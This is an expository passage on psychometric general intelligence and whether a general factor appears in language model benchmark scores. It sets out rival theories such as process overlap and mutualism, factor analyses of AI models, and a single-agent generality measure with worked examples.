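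According to *Guest Editors' Introduction to The Special Issue "Network Psychometrics in Action"* (Marsman and Rhemtulla, 2022), Spearman also proposed in 1927 that the scores were correlated because general intelligence is a stable, unobservable trait that gives rise to them. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, separates psychometric *g*, the statistical factor, from psychological *g*, a single capacity that causes people to do well or badly. Anyone with the scores can calculate psychometric *g*, but psychological *g*, which Spearman's theory assumes, is one of several possible explanations for it.

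### Rival explanations

In 1916 Godfrey Thomson proposed that test scores correlate because the tests draw on some of the same small mental processes, which *How Executive Processes Explain the Overlap* calls "bonds". Suppose a mind has 1,000 such processes, each strong or weak independently of the others, and each test draws on a random half of them. Any two tests will share about 250 of the 500 processes each uses, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5. Human test scores correlate roughly this strongly, but in this example no single process produces the correlation. Hanson's collection of modules could produce a general factor in the same way.

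Process overlap theory, a more recent version of this idea, holds that each test draws on both specialised processes and attention processes shared by many domains (*Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*). *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* adds that strength in one specialised process can make up for weakness in another from the same domain, but nothing can make up for weakness in a shared process. Someone who knows many words may still fail a vocabulary test, as well as a spatial puzzle, if she cannot keep the question in mind.

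A third explanation is that each ability grows partly by itself and partly because of the others. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* describes how van der Maas and colleagues adapted equations from ecology to express this idea, which they called mutualism. A child with a large vocabulary can follow more difficult explanations, for instance, and a child who reasons well can work out what new words mean. Abilities that were unrelated at first can become correlated in this way.

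Mutualism, unlike the other theories, predicts that being better at one ability leads to larger gains in another. Kievit and colleagues tested this in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* (2017). They studied 785 people aged 14 to 25 and tested 566 of them twice, about a year and a half apart. People with better vocabularies made larger gains in reasoning, and those who reasoned better made larger gains in vocabulary. Kievit, Hofman and Nation found the same pattern in 227 children aged six to eight in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children* (2019). This is good evidence that a single fixed trait is not the whole explanation, but the studies were observational, so something else, such as a good school, might have contributed to both kinds of gain.

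Many overlapping or cooperating processes could produce the same correlations between human scores as a universal instrument of the kind Descartes described, so the general factor in those scores does not show whether people have such an instrument.

### Correlation without breadth

Correlations also leave out how high the scores are. Imagine two groups of three AI systems, each of which takes the same three tests:

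| System | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak A | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Weak B | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Weak C | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Strong A | 90 | 95 | 95 |
| Strong B | 95 | 90 | 95 |
| Strong C | 95 | 95 | 90 |

Within the weak group, every correlation is 1, and a single factor accounts for all the variance. Within the strong group, every correlation is −0.5, because a system that does slightly worse on one test does slightly better on another. A factor on which all three tests load positively could not produce these correlations. Yet every strong system does well on all three tests, while no weak system gets more than half marks on any of them.

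Adding 50 points to every score in the weak group would make its members much more capable without changing any correlation. If every system scored 100 on every test, the correlations would be undefined because the scores would not vary.

Ilić and Gignac describe a proposal by Gignac and Szodorai to use the term "artificial general intelligence" for a pattern of positive correlations instead of a level of ability. By that definition, the weak group would show AGI and the strong group would not. The proposal matches how psychologists use "general", but it is nearly the reverse of what most people want to know about an AI system.

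A strong general factor can also coexist with surprising failures. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found a general factor in the scores of 156 language models on ten benchmarks. They then gave ten models tests adapted from neuropsychology. In one, the player opens boxes to find a token, which then moves to a box that has not held it before. Eleven people averaged about 0.96 out of 1 on an easy version with pictures. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41, even though, unlike the people, it could see a record of all its moves. The newer Gemini 3 Pro scored 1, and the best models matched or exceeded people when the tests were in text, so this weakness may not last. But the correlations between benchmarks could not have ruled it out.

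### The general factor in language models

One of the first factor analyses of language models, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), covered 29 models and 27 tasks and found three factors. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard, removed apparent near copies, and analysed the remaining 591 on 12 tests of reasoning, reading, mathematics and knowledge. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, and one general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. Both figures are higher than those usually found in humans.

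Part of the difference comes from the tests. Many had hundreds or thousands of questions, which makes scores more reliable and so raises the correlations between them. Among the six tests with 52 questions or fewer, the average correlation was 0.63. All 12 tests were also text-based, whereas broad human test batteries include spatial problems. Ilić and Gignac left open whether the models had intelligence or only "achievement", meaning knowledge and skill acquired in training.

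Krakauer compared the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science. A single component, calculated slightly differently from a factor, accounted for 90% of the variance. He then left out the science benchmark and looked at shorter periods. The component's share was 92% for eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% for seven models from the following six months, and 64% for four later models.

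Krakauer interprets the fall as a sign that developers had stopped using the same approach and that their models were specialising, with some spending much longer on reasoning. He acknowledges that four models are too few to establish this. When he shuffled the scores of seven models on the four benchmarks to destroy any real relationship, the first component's share still reached 64% in about one shuffle in 20. With four models, chance would produce a share that large more often.

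He had somewhat better evidence for an earlier decline, from 92% to 77%, between two groups of seven models on all five benchmarks. Over the same period, the average score rose from 59% to 80%. Specialisation may explain the decline, but scores near the top of a test also leave little room for models to differ, and the small differences that remain may be mostly noise. In either case, the general factor weakened while the models improved overall, much as in the comparison between the weak and strong groups.

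### Release dates, size and shared training

Newer models tend to be better at everything, which can make unrelated abilities correlate. Suppose developers release models at a steady rate for four years, and typical scores on two tests both rise by ten points a year. Individual models differ from the typical score by about five points, independently on each test. The correlation between the tests is then about 0.84 across all four years, even though it is zero among models released at the same time.

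Krakauer adjusted for this by measuring how far each model was above or below the trend for its release date. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, so the trend explained some of the general factor but not most of it.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, made a similar adjustment for release date with a larger set of recent models. The data came from a July 2026 leaderboard with 421 configurations, counting the same model separately at different reasoning settings. Of these, 96 had scores on all 12 benchmarks. One component accounted for 79% of the total variance. In a related analysis with three factors, the first factor accounted for 74.5% of the variance shared by the benchmarks before the adjustment and 59.6% after it. The size of this drop is very uncertain, and the data are compatible with no drop at all. Zhu also points out that removing the trend removes real progress,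 since later models have better data and training methods.

In a separate test, Zhu predicted scores on each of four benchmarks of professional work and tool use from the other 11. A simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. Other prediction methods were less accurate overall and did not show this advantage. One overall score is therefore a useful summary of these models, though it probably leaves something out.

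Model size has a similar effect to release date. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) analysed language models on 19 reasoning and language tasks and found a dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared. He concluded that this factor was largely a stand-in for the number of parameters, the adjustable values in a model. After he controlled for size, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Size could be a common cause of the scores, since a larger network may be better at many tasks. But developers set the size when they build a model, and its effect on scores does not show that the model has a single underlying ability.

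The number of models in such studies can also be misleading. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 4,000 entries on a public leaderboard, many of which were modified versions of a few base models. A thousand versions of one model provide much less evidence than a thousand models that different teams trained from scratch. The study allowed for this and still found a strong general factor that increased with model size. However, once the general factor was removed, several training choices were associated with better instruction-following but worse results on a test of reasoning about stories.

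Training data can still make abilities correlate after adjusting for the models' date, size or family resemblance. Krakauer notes that the models learned from overlapping collections of internet text. If one developer uses more text about both law and medicine than another, its model will probably do better in both fields, even if knowing law doesn't help with medicine. Transfer experiments such as Huan and colleagues' are better evidence than correlations that one ability supports another.

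### Measuring one system

One system's scores are not enough to calculate a correlation across systems. A person's score on the general factor reflects how well she does compared with others, not how evenly she performs across tasks. A population with a strong general factor can still include a few extreme specialists.

*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) proposed a measure of generality that works for a single person, animal or machine. It depends on whether the agent succeeds at all tasks up to some level of difficulty. In one example, two agents each solve 15 of 24 problems. The first solves the easy problems in all four domains and struggles with harder ones. The second solves problems at every level of difficulty but fails everything in one domain. They have the same average,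 but the first agent is more general by this measure.

To calculate the measure, we plot the agent's success rate at each level of difficulty. Its capability, C, is the area under this curve. We then multiply the success rate by the difficulty at each point and find the area under the new curve, M. The spread is

S = √(2M − C<sup>2</sup>),

and generality is 1/S. If an agent succeeds at everything up to some difficulty and fails at everything beyond it, the spread is zero and its generality is infinite.

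Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10, and three agents all have a capability of 5:

| Agent's successes | M | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks up to difficulty 5, none above | 12.5 | 0 | Infinite |
| Half the tasks at every difficulty | 25 | 5 | 0.20 |
| No tasks up to difficulty 5, all above | 37.5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |

The second agent might have mastered half the domains and know nothing about the rest. The measure captures this unevenness without anyone having to define the boundaries between domains. However, an agent that succeeded at random half the time would get the same score, so a low score doesn't prove that an agent is a specialist.

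Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the measure to 496 people who each attempted 23 maze problems. No single factor accounted for more than 12.3% of the variance in their results, yet some individuals were very general in the new sense. On a test of completing letter series, two programs that looked for arithmetic patterns were highly capable but less general than most of the people. They solved some difficult series that followed those patterns but failed on easy ones that didn't. On another test, simple learning programs were more general than people of similar capability.

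An assistant that could do all very easy tasks and nothing else would be perfectly general by this measure, so we need to measure capability as well as generality. As with Majumdar's definition, the result depends on which tasks we include.

A system's measured generality also depends on the difficulty scale. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues prefer scales based on the task itself, such as the number of smells a rat has to remember, because a scale based on how often other agents succeed makes the measure depend on the population again. But it is hard to find a scale that covers both mathematics and housework. If difficulty means difficulty for people, a system that proves famous theorems but can't load a washing machine has failed an easy task while succeeding at very hard ones, which lowers its generality. Loading the washing machine might be the harder task if difficulty means the amount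 of computation a robot needs, and the failure would then count much less.
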